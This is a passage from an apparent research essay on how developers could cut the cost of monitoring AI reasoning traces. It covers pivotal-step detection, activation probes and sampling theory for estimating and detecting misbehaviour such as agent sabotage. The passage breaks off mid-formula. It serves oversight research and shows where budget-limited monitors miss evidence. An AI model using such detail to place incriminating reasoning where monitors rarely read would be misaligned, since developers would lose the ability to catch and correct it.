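The jump may be less important than the method makes it look. The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, so confidence had to rise substantially somewhere. They also used forced answers, so the boundary in the base-16 problem would probably fall near the sentence that works out 19 bits, long after sentence 13 had changed the model's approach.

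To test the boundary, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers before it and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61%. When they altered 50%, the figures fell to 72% and 27%. The text after the boundary clearly matters less, but altering half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

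Stopping at the boundary can shorten reasoning by up to 55% according to the paper's abstract, but by up to 35% according to its conclusion. The higher figure comes with a less reliable detector. On MATH-500, the probe for Gemma saved a median of 55% of tokens but fired too early in 16% of traces and missed the boundary in 25%. The trade-off between savings and accuracy is clearer with GPT-OSS-20B. Stopping at the first signal saved 39% of tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles the saving was only 6%, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

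If the text after the boundary is useless, it makes more sense for the model to stop writing there than for a monitor to skip the rest. The developer then saves the cost of generating the text as well as the cost of monitoring it, and the monitor still reads everything the model writes. Stopping early also leaves less for selective review to save.

*Reasoning Theater* found that models commit to an answer even earlier on easy questions. It trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at least 90% confident from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 traces. If the probe is right, about 41% of the 522 traces contain no pivotal step, because the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

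On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy, averaged over many traces, rose gradually. This can be consistent with the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found on the same questions, because jumps at different places in different traces would average out to a gradual rise.

Searching for phrases such as "wait" might help a monitor choose which traces to read, but it wouldn't reliably find the important steps within them. *Reasoning Theater* found that reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were about twice as common, per step, in traces where the probe was less confident (0.045 against 0.020). Within a trace, though, they didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after such a shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift. The results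 also changed with the size of the window.

### Decorative steps

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored every step separately and found influential and uninfluential steps mixed throughout the trace, so no single boundary separates them.

They alter the numbers in a step by up to three and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its original answer when it has to answer straight away. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

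score = ½ ( |change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered| ).

The second test detects steps whose content also appears elsewhere. Suppose that altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier text is intact, but from 50% to 20% when it isn't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The first test alone would have given 0.02, making the step look nearly useless.

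Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7, which would be about nine and three steps in a 144-step trace.

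This is the best evidence that influence is concentrated in individual steps, but a step can get a low score even if the model relied on it. This happens when the model notices that a number in the step was altered and ignores the altered number. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, where this could easily happen.

Pruning steps provides a check on their scores. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the reasoning shrank by a third, to 67% of its original length.

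### Little of this comes from agents

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics, logic or multiple-choice questions with a known answer. A coding agent can succeed in many ways, and it chooses actions as well as writing text. Scalena and colleagues warn that a commitment boundary may not exist in tasks like this, or may look quite different.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each decision affects the outcome when agents answer questions by searching the web. At each decision point, they sampled alternative actions and let the agent continue from each one to the end. They calculated the standard deviation of the final reward across the alternatives, which is high when the choice matters. Of 294 decision points in 70 tasks, more than half had almost no effect on the outcome, and around 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. If the reward is 1 for success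 and 0 for failure, a standard deviation above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the alternatives succeeded.

So influence was concentrated in these runs too, but they averaged only about four decision points, and every question had a known answer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports much longer runs, averaging 28 steps on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and 33 on TerminalBench, which sets tasks in a command line. Some runs reached 200. A step here is one turn of the agent and may contain many sentences of reasoning. The paper addresses early errors that compound through the many later steps that depend on them. If this is common, the early error is pivotal, and each later chance to correct it might be too.

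In research on debugging agents, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step where a correct action, followed by correct behaviour from then on, would have turned failure into success. The critical error is the earliest of these. Every failed run with a decisive error therefore has exactly one critical error by definition, so finding one does not show that influence is concentrated in a few steps.

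### What rollouts cost

The most direct way to find influential steps is to measure their counterfactual importance with rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence on traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Rollouts that start just before one sentence also start just after the previous one, so each position needs only one set.

If a rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, it averages half the trace, or about 2,100 tokens. The total is then

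144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens,

which is 7,200 times the length of the trace. These are also tokens that the model has to write. If writing costs five times as much as reading, as in the earlier illustration, then measuring influence costs as much as reading the trace 36,000 times.

Even with fewer rollouts, the method is too expensive. One rollout per sentence still adds up to 72 times the length of the trace and gives almost no information about probabilities. Even a single rollout from the middle of the trace costs as much as reading about 10,500 tokens, or two and a half times the whole trace, so a monitor with similar prices per token could have read everything for less. The stricter measure from Macar and colleagues costs more because it resamples again whenever an idea reappears.

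Measuring influence with rollouts therefore can't save money on the trace being measured. It might be worth doing for one serious incident that people will study for hours, but not for routine monitoring.

What rollouts can do is supply training labels for a cheaper predictor. Suppose a developer measures *N* traces of *n* steps each, with *R* rollouts per step, and writing a token costs *k* times as much as reading one. If the predictor then lets the monitor skip a fraction *f* of every later trace, the developer recovers the cost after

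*M* = *N n R k* / (2*f*)

traces. The length of the traces cancels out. With 1,000 labelled traces, 144 steps, 100 rollouts, a price ratio of five and 80% of the text skipped, *M* is 45 million. With ten rollouts per step it is 4.5 million. A company with a very large fleet of agents might reach those numbers before it replaced the model, while a small developer wouldn't. The sum leaves out the cost of running the predictor and assumes that the monitor misses nothing important by skipping, so it is optimistic.

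Forcing answers takes much less compute. If the system keeps the text it has already processed in memory, each extra pass handles only a short prompt and an answer. At 15 tokens each, 145 passes add about 2,200 tokens, or roughly half the length of the trace. That could be practical, although Scalena and colleagues consider the compute for their version prohibitive because it takes up to one pass per sentence, plus one. The method would find only the point where the model has enough information to answer, and it requires a task with a short answer.

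### Predicting importance from activations

Predicting a step's importance from activations the model has already computed takes the least compute. Nikankin and colleagues trained activation probes, small neural networks that classify a step as important or removable. The input is the step's activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens.

The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A step's activations depend only on that step and the text before it, so the prediction is available as soon as the step is written, and a live monitor could use it to decide immediately whether to review the step. When the model processed each step without the earlier text, the probes' accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text and judged one step at a time, was right at most 60% of the time, even when given the full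 trace.

That 80% would not carry over to a real trace. The test set was balanced, with equal numbers of important and removable steps, and in a real trace important steps are the minority. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are important. If a fraction *q* of all steps is important, the probe flags a fraction *s* of the important ones, and it correctly leaves alone a fraction *r* of the others, then

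precision = *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)).

Take a trace of 100 steps in which one step in five is important, with *s* and *r* both 80%. The probe flags 16 of the 20 important steps and also 16 of the 80 unimportant ones. Precision is 50%, and the monitor reads 32 steps to see 16 that matter. The rarer the important steps, the worse this gets:

| Important steps per 100 | Steps flagged | Important steps among them | Precision |
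|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| 10 | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 2 | 21 | 1.6 | 8% |

The probe is still useful. In the second row, the monitor reads about a third of the steps, and these include 80% of the important ones, compared with about a third if the steps were chosen at random. Low precision does less harm here than it would in an alarm, because a wrongly flagged step adds only a little reading.

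A balanced accuracy of 80% can also hide different kinds of error. A probe could flag 95% of the important steps and correctly skip 65% of the rest, or flag 65% and skip 95%. In a 100-step chain with 20 important steps, the monitor would read 47 steps and miss one important step with the first probe, or read 17 and miss seven with the second. A developer can usually move between such settings by changing the probe's threshold, but can't tell from the balanced accuracy alone how good the available trade-offs are.

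The bigger problem is that the test leaves out 40% to 53% of the shortened trace. Nikankin and colleagues labelled steps as removable if they dropped out in the first round of removal and as important if they survived to the end, but did not label steps that dropped out in between. They reasoned that importance is a matter of degree and that the extremes would give the cleanest labels. This is sensible for testing whether models represent importance at all, but a monitor has to decide about the middle steps too.

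For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HARP, 100 steps of the shortened trace would contain about 25 important steps, 31 removable ones and 44 without a label. If the probe flagged half of the unlabelled steps, which is only a guess, it would flag about 48 steps in all, 20 of them important, and the monitor would read nearly half the text.

The reported accuracy is probably also a little high. The researchers report each probe's best test result over 30 rounds of training. They also appear to have split the data by step, which could put steps from the same trace in both the training and test sets.

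### Who can use such a predictor

A probe needs a model's activations. The developer has them, but an outside auditor or a customer who reaches the model over the internet doesn't.

Nikankin and colleagues found a way around this, though they draw a different conclusion from it. They gave one model's traces to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict which steps were important for the first. The probe worked about as well as one trained on the first model's activations. An auditor who can see the trace could therefore run it through a small open model and probe that model's activations. This takes one pass over the trace by the small model, which is still much less compute than a pass by a frontier monitor. The auditor would have to train the probe on that particular small model, because probes trained on one model and applied to another were only 50%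 to 70% accurate.

The paper argues that text alone is probably not enough to detect which steps are important. But the second model saw only the text, so its probe must have used information recoverable from the text. It seems more likely that Gemini scored poorly because it had only a written definition, while the probes learned from thousands of labelled steps. A text-reading model trained on the same labels might do much better.

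Results from Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, support the same conclusion. They reran a reasoning model many times with parts of the prompt removed, then trained a copy of the model to predict from a single trace how much each removal would change the answer. The copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same traces, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. With further training, it could also predict whether the original model had relied on a hint from the user.

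The proposal needs this pattern, in which compute-heavy reruns supply labels for a predictor that then takes very little compute to use. However, Levy and colleagues predicted the influence of parts of the prompt, not of reasoning steps, and tested small models on word problems, factual claims and logic. Their method also starts from the monitored model's weights, which an outsider wouldn't have.

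For agents, Shen and colleagues used a simpler signal: how uncertain the model was among a few possible actions sampled at each decision point. Uncertainty tended to be higher at decisions that mattered more. The reported effect size implies that a high-influence decision point would show more uncertainty than a low-influence one about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. Sampling an action takes far less compute than sampling the rest of a run, but it still requires generating new text at every decision point.

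None of these predictors was trained to find steps that influence misbehaviour. The labels from Nikankin and colleagues record whether a model still gets a mathematics problem right, and a developer can't label a different outcome for the same cost. Suppose one sentence raises an agent's chance of sabotage from 0.1% to 1%. If the developer ran 100 rollouts from just before that sentence and 100 from just after it, they would expect 0.1 cases and one case, far too few to tell the difference. With 1,000 rollouts from each point, the expected numbers are one and ten, and the difference would usually show. The labels would then cost ten times as much, and recovering that cost would take 450 million traces instead of 45 million.

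## What sampling theory says can be saved

This section estimates how much reading a developer would save with a predictor that found every pivotal step at no cost. Statisticians worked out most of the answer long before language models existed, because people who plan surveys and searches also have to decide where to look on a limited budget. Nobody appears to have tested their results on the sentences of a chain of thought, so the savings given here for reasoning traces are calculated from invented rates.

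How much sampling can save depends on why the developer is reading the traces. A developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves, for instance before deciding whether to release it, from a modest sample, because the sampled traces represent the unread ones. A sample is not enough to catch every misbehaving trace before it does harm, because any that go unread are missed.

### Estimating how often problems occur

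Divide all the steps in a large collection of traces into groups, such as pivotal and ordinary steps. Group *h* makes up a share *Wₕ* of the steps, and a fraction *rₕ* of its steps contain a problem. A monitor reads *nₕ* steps chosen at random from each group, and the developer combines the observed rates in proportion to the groups' sizes. The variance of the resulting estimate, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to another, is

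variance = Σ *Wₕ*² *Sₕ*² / *nₕ*, where *Sₕ* = √(*rₕ*(1 − *rₕ*)).

*Sₕ* is the standard deviation within the group. It is zero if all the steps are alike and largest if half of them contain a problem.

One more read in group *h* lowers the variance by about *Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ*². If this reduction is larger for one group than for another, moving a read from the second to the first improves the estimate. At the best allocation the reduction is therefore the same for every group, which happens when *nₕ* is proportional to *WₕSₕ*. Larger groups and more varied groups therefore get more reads. Neyman (1934) derived this rule, now known as Neyman allocation, in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*.

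The usual alternative is proportional sampling, which gives each group reads according to its size alone. With *n* reads in total, the two variances are

Neyman: (Σ *WₕSₕ*)² / *n*  proportional: Σ *WₕSₕ*² / *n*.

Carpentier and Munos note in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo* that the gap between proportional and Neyman allocation grows with the differences between the groups' standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, Neyman allocation gains nothing.

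Suppose that 20% of steps are pivotal, and that 10% of pivotal steps and 0.1% of the others contain a problem. The standard deviations are then 0.3 and about 0.032. The estimate of the overall problem rate has a variance of (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.032)² / *n* ≈ 0.0073/*n* under Neyman allocation and 0.0188/*n* under proportional sampling. Neyman allocation therefore needs about 39% as many reads for the same precision, and 70% of those reads go to pivotal steps. To estimate the overall rate of 2.08% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, a monitor would have to read about 1,800 steps instead of 4,700.

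The saving depends heavily on how often ordinary steps contain problems. If the rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, Neyman allocation needs 75% of the reads. Pivotal steps are still ten times as likely to contain a problem, but when rates are small, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the rate, so it is only about three times as large for pivotal steps. If ordinary steps never contained a problem, the figure would be 20%, the lowest that any allocation between these two groups can reach.

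These figures assume that every step takes the same compute to read. When steps differ, the best number of reads in a group is also inversely proportional to the square root of the compute per read, according to *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistics office (GUS). If pivotal steps took four times as much compute to read as other steps, the ratio of pivotal reads to other reads would be halved.

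Neyman was wary of pushing the rule too far. In a survey of Polish workers, he thought it was not always wise to leave out districts where workers made up only 5% of the population and study those where they made up 60%. The 5% districts might contain just as many workers in total, and their family lives might be quite different. Similarly, the ordinary steps in a trace outnumber the pivotal ones and may contain different problems. Neyman also warned that wrong quotas can give a worse estimate than proportional sampling.

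For a sample of 15% of a population, Neyman thought it much safer to draw 3,000 small units than 30 large ones, because people in the same district resemble each other. Sentences in the same trace are presumably alike too. Checking one sentence from each of a thousand traces should therefore give a better estimate of the overall rate than checking ten complete traces of a hundred sentences each, as long as the monitor can judge a sentence on its own.

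### Correcting for unequal inspection

A developer may already be reading some steps more often than others in order to catch misbehaviour, and may want to estimate the rate of problems from the same reads. A simple count would be too high if pivotal steps contain more problems, because they are overrepresented. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard correction. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if step *i* contains a problem and 0 if it doesn't, and let *pᵢ* be its inspection probability. The estimate of the total number of problems is

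total ≈ Σ *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*, summed over the steps that the monitor read.

A problem with a 10% chance of being inspected counts as ten problems if the monitor finds it and zero if it doesn't, so it counts as one on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any inspection probabilities above zero.

Being right on average may not be much comfort. If the monitor inspects each step independently, the variance of the estimate is

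variance = Σ *yᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ*, summed over all steps,

which becomes very large if there are problems in steps with tiny inspection probabilities. Take 1,000 traces of 100 steps with the same rates as before. There are 2,000 problems among the 20,000 pivotal steps and 80 among the 80,000 ordinary ones. A developer inspects pivotal steps with probability 10% and ordinary ones with probability 0.1%, which comes to about 2,080 reads.

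Each problem found in an ordinary step now counts as 1,000. The true total is 2,080. In about 92% of samples, the monitor finds no problems in ordinary steps, and the estimate is near 2,000. In most of the other samples it finds one, and the estimate is about 3,000. The 80 problems in ordinary steps make up less than 4% of the total but cause 82% of the estimate's variance.

Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, ridiculed this property with a story about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and divide the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. Sambo is selected, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the large elephant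 Jumbo had been selected, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Every possible estimate is absurd, even though the average over all possible draws is exactly right.

One remedy is to limit the weights. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) treats any inspection probability below a chosen threshold as if it equaled the threshold. With a threshold of 1% in the example, a problem found in an ordinary step would count as 100 instead of 1,000. The estimate would be steadier, but the 80 problems in ordinary steps would add only 8 to it on average.

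Another remedy is an inspection floor, a minimum inspection probability that the developer gives to every step, however little influence it has. With a floor of 1%, the monitor in the example reads about 800 ordinary steps instead of 80, which increases the total number of reads by about a third. The estimate's standard error falls from about 313 to 161, and the estimate stays right on average.

### Catching each case

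For detection, suppose that a misbehaving trace contains exactly one incriminating step. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that it is step *i*, *pᵢ* the inspection probability, and *gᵢ* the chance that a monitor recognises the evidence if it reads the step. Then

detection rate = Σ *qᵢ pᵢ gᵢ*, with expected cost Σ *pᵢcᵢ* no greater than the budget.

Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, solved a slightly more general version of this problem, in which a searcher looks for an object in a set of boxes and may overlook it even in the right one. The solution is to rank the searches by the chance of success per unit of cost, here *qᵢgᵢ*/*cᵢ*, and run them in that order until the budget runs out. If a plan includes a search with a lower ratio and leaves out one with a higher ratio, shifting a little of the budget from the first to the second always improves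 the plan. The ranking is exactly optimal if the searcher can randomize whether to run the last search when the remaining budget covers only part of it. If not, a different selection of whole searches can be better, although the difference is small when each search uses a small part of the total budget.

The ranking doesn't include a step's influence, so influence helps only if it predicts where the evidence is, how easy the evidence is to recognise, or how much effort the step takes to read.

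Following the ranking also conflicts with estimating how often problems occur, because an estimate requires the monitor to sometimes read every kind of step. To detect the most problems, the monitor should always read the steps at the top of the list and never those at the bottom, so the developer would learn nothing about problems there. Setting a minimum inspection rate for every kind of step would provide some of that information, but the monitor would detect fewer problems on the same budget.

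Kadane's solution also covers repeated searches. Suppose a monitor recognises evidence 70% of the time, and the chance that a step contains evidence is 4% for pivotal steps and 0.25% for ordinary ones. The first reading of a pivotal step catches the misbehaviour with probability 0.04 × 0.7 = 2.8%. A second reading helps only if the first missed something, so it adds 0.84%, and a third adds 0.25%. The first reading of an ordinary step adds 0.175%. The best plan would therefore be to read every pivotal step three times before reading any ordinary step. This assumes that each reading succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful if the same model rereads the same sentence. The assumption is more plausible if the readings come from several different monitors, like those that OpenAI runs on its own agents.

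All the probabilities in the ranking are the developer's beliefs. As *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) points out, an optimal plan maximises the detection probability calculated from the searcher's beliefs, which may differ from the true one. A developer who overestimates the share of evidence in pivotal steps will therefore overestimate the detection rate. If the monitor reads only pivotal steps, the cases it catches won't correct the mistake.

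### A trace of 100 steps

Suppose a trace has 100 steps, 20 of them pivotal. Suppose also that the evidence of misbehaviour is in a pivotal step in 80% of misbehaving traces and in an ordinary step in the rest, and that the monitor always detects it when it checks that step. In a misbehaving trace, each pivotal step then has a 4% chance of containing the evidence and each ordinary step a 0.25% chance, so checking a pivotal step is 16 times as likely to reveal it.

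Reading the 20 pivotal steps gives a detection rate of 80%. Uniform sampling, which inspects every step with the same probability, would need 80 steps to match that. But each further percentage point requires reading four ordinary steps, so reaching 90% takes 20 + 40 = 60 steps and reaching 99% takes 96. The final column of the table assumes that the monitor, instead of knowing exactly which steps are pivotal, uses a probe that flags 80% of them and 20% of the others. This is in line with the accuracy that Nikankin and colleagues reported for their own definition of importance. The monitor reads the flagged steps first and then a random selection of the rest.

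| Detection rate required | Steps read, uniform sampling | Steps read, pivotal steps known | Steps read, pivotal steps predicted by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 13 | 24 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 58 |
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 79 |
| 95% | 95 | 80 | 89 |
| 99% | 99 | 96 | 98 |

When the pivotal steps are known, concentrating review on them cuts the reading by 75% if the developer can accept missing one case in five, by a third if the limit is one in ten, and by 3% if it is one in a hundred. When the probe identifies the pivotal steps, the 75% saving falls to 28%, because four of the 20 pivotal steps are among the 68 steps it didn't flag.

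There is a simple formula behind this. If a share *a* of the steps holds a share *b* of the evidence, and the required detection rate *D* is at least *b*, then the share of steps that the monitor can skip is

skipped = (1 − *D*)(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

In the example, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the monitor can skip 4% of the steps for each 1% of cases the developer is willing to miss, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. To skip half the steps and still catch 99% of cases, the pivotal fifth of the steps would have to hold 98.4% of the evidence.

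If the monitor can miss evidence in the steps it reads, it can skip fewer steps and still reach the same detection rate. If it recognises the evidence only 90% of the time, reading the 20 pivotal steps gives a detection rate of 72%, and reaching 80% takes 56 steps. Even reading every step catches only 90% of cases, so a developer who needs a 90% detection rate can't skip any.

The example assumes that a misbehaving trace contains only one incriminating sentence, which may understate the benefit of concentrating oversight. A model that misbehaves may write several, and the monitor needs to find only one. Suppose there are three, and each has an 80% chance of being in a pivotal step, independently of the others. A monitor that reads only the 20 pivotal steps would miss all three 0.8% of the time, so its detection rate would be 99.2%. Uniform sampling would still need about 80 steps to match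 that. But if the three sentences tend to fall together inside or outside the pivotal steps, as they would if some models discussed their plans only in passing remarks, the detection rate moves back towards the 80% of the single-sentence case. The number of independent pieces of evidence in a misbehaving trace may therefore matter as much as how concentrated they are in pivotal steps, and a developer could measure both on known cases of misbehaviour.

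Reading fewer steps can also reduce false alarms. If the monitor judges each step separately and wrongly flags one innocent step in a thousand, it will flag about 2% of innocent traces when it reads 20 steps and about 7.7% when it reads 80. At a detection rate of 80%, concentrating oversight on pivotal steps would then reduce human reviewers' work by about the same proportion as the monitor's, but at 99% it would hardly reduce the reviewers' work at all.

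Estimation also requires far less reading than detection. A million traces like these contain 100 million steps, but the earlier estimate of a 2% rate took only a few thousand reads, a number that doesn't grow with the size of the collection. Neyman allocation would save 2,900 of those reads. A detection rate of 99% requires reading nearly every step. Concentration saves only 3% of that reading, a smaller share than in estimation, but this still amounts to three million reads.

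### The cost of context

The example assumes that the monitor can judge each step in isolation, which it can't always do. Suppose the monitor must also read four neighbouring steps to understand each pivotal step, and no two pivotal steps share a neighbour. The monitor then reads 20 × 5 = 100 steps, which is the whole trace, so it saves nothing.

If the monitor needs only two neighbouring steps as context for each pivotal step, it reads 60 steps. It can also check the 40 ordinary steps among them, which raises the detection rate from 80% to 90%. The monitor reads less when pivotal steps are close enough to share context. If they come in five blocks of four, and each block needs four steps of context, it reads 40 steps in total. How the pivotal steps are spread through a trace therefore affects how much the monitor reads almost as much as how many there are.

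Researchers checking mathematical reasoning have built selectors that pick out only the earlier steps a given step relies on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to identify these steps, with the entire solution up to that point in the prompt. That makes sense for finding errors, but it would not reduce how much a monitor reads, because the monitor would have to read the whole solution to choose its context. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes a similar method and another that asks a model about each pair of steps separately. For 20 pivotal steps spread evenly through a trace of 100, the pairwise method takes about 1,000 queries.

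Choosing a fixed window of the few preceding steps takes no computation. Such a window may also be good enough much of the time, since Lee and colleagues found that linking each step to the ones just before it predicted the dependencies in a trace about as well as attention suppression did. It would leave out relevant context when a step refers to something much earlier, as does the sentence near the end of the base-16 trace that explains why the two answers differed.

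### Learning the rates from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of each group, which the developer doesn't know before reading any steps. Neyman suggested estimating it with a preliminary enquiry, now usually called a pilot. The developer reads a few steps from each group, estimates the standard deviations, and uses them to divide the remaining reads among the groups.

This works badly for rare problems. If 0.1% of ordinary steps have problems and the monitor reads ten, it has a 99% chance of finding none. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no further reads to ordinary steps. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the same failure in experiments with treatment and control groups. In simulations calibrated to four field experiments, a pilot of 30 observations led to an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine designs,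 because the rule sometimes left one group with no observations.

Small pilots can do harm even when they don't produce a zero. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) compares the rule with an equal split between treatment and control. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the equal split was better whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrowed to 0.81–1.23. Within these ranges, the rule lost more precision from chance differences in the pilot than it gained from the real difference between the standard deviations.

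Cai and Rafi also advise against the rule when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. They measure this with kurtosis, the statistic that Bogdan and colleagues used to identify receiver heads. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a step contains a problem one time in a thousand, the kurtosis of the outcome is about 1,000, so pilots for rare misbehaviour are among the least reliable.

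One way to make the rule safer is to ensure that no estimated standard deviation can be zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this when auditing a model's answers by taking a pilot of ten outputs from each group and adding half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each group's results. In the running example, suppose the pilot finds one problem in ten pivotal steps and none in ten ordinary ones. The adjustment turns these into rates of 13.6% and 4.5%. The second is 45 times the true rate, so only 29% of the remaining reads go to the pivotal steps instead of the ideal 70%. The allocation still needs only 70% as many reads as proportional sampling for the same precision, but the adjustment gives up half of the possible saving.

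Yamin instead proposes calculating a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applying Neyman's formula to the midpoints. When the pilot is small, the intervals are wide and the allocation stays close to an equal split. With more data, it moves towards Neyman's. In the simulations, this rule never lost more than 0.09 percentage points of precision compared with an equal split. For a total of *n* observations, Yamin recommends a pilot of about *n*^(2/3), which is 100 out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of a million. The guarantee assumes that outcomes have known limits, as yes-or-no judgements do. It also assumes that the pilot comes from the same population as the later observations, which a developer who has just updated the model can't be sure of.

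A predictor could supply the standard deviations instead of a pilot, but it can be wrong even when its confidence is high. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used an automatic judge's scores to decide how many human labels each group of outputs should get. In one dataset, people approved only 77% of the outputs in the highest-scoring group, so the labels still varied a lot and the rule had given that group too few. A probe that overestimated how likely ordinary steps are to be harmless would cause the same mistake.

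### Learning while reading

The developer can also update the allocation as results come in. Carpentier and Munos treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Here each group is a machine, and each read improves the estimate and shows how varied the group is.

Their algorithm, MC-UCB, reads two items from each group. From then on it always reads from the group with the highest value of

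(*Wₕ*/*nₕ*) × (*Ŝₕ* + *b*/√*nₕ*),

where *Ŝₕ* is the standard deviation observed so far, *nₕ* is the number of reads so far, and *b* is a constant that sets how cautious the algorithm is. The term *b*/√*nₕ* is a bonus for ignorance. A group that has looked clean in five reads keeps a high value because five reads are weak evidence, and the bonus shrinks as they accumulate. Even a group with no variation at all gets about *n*^(2/3) reads out of *n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. So the algorithm has a kind of inspection floor built in, although the floor becomes a smaller share of the reading as the budget grows.

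Carpentier and Munos prove that the algorithm's extra error, compared with an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations, shrinks faster than the error itself. With enough reads, not knowing the standard deviations in advance therefore adds almost nothing to the error in relative terms. The proof assumes fixed groups of known size, independent draws, and outcomes without heavy tails, a technical condition that any yes-or-no judgement meets. However, the constants in the bounds run into the hundreds, while the ideal error in the running example is 0.0073/*n*. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to be useful for a budget of a few thousand reads, and a developer would have to test the algorithm on real traces.

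Active testing gives each item its own probability of being selected. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) estimates how badly a model performs on a test set without having people label all of it. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the first model's error on each unlabelled item. The method picks an item at random, with a higher probability for larger predicted errors, and has someone label it. It can then retrain the surrogate and pick again. Weights similar to those of Horvitz and Thompson correct for the uneven selection.

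On image classification, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. These measured savings are similar in size to the 39% in the calculated example. The estimate is right on average however poor the surrogate is, as long as every item can be chosen. Kossen and colleagues therefore gave every item a minimum probability of being chosen, so that no weight could grow without limit.

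A poor surrogate can still make the estimate less precise than uniform sampling would. This happened when the researchers trained an image classifier on only 250 examples and used its own uncertainty to choose which items to label. The classifier was confident about some of its worst mistakes, so the method seldom chose them. Surrogates that differed from the classifier did better, even a simple one of another type that was no more accurate overall. This is a reason not to rely entirely on the monitored model's own activations to choose which reasoning steps to check.

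All these methods estimate averages. A developer could use them to learn which kinds of steps contain evidence and then rank steps for detection, but none guarantees a detection rate.

### Reading on only when suspicion rises

The plans so far are fixed before the monitor starts reading a trace, but it could instead decide after each step whether to continue. The simplest version stops as soon as it finds clear evidence. Kadane shows that the same ranking, by chance of success per unit of effort, also minimises the expected effort of a search that stops when it finds the object. But stopping early saves reading only on traces that contain misbehaviour. If 100 traces in a million do, it saves nothing on the other 999,900.

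To save money, the monitor has to stop reading innocent traces early. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. After each step, the monitor calculates

Λ = *P*(everything read so far | misbehaving) / *P*(everything read so far | innocent).

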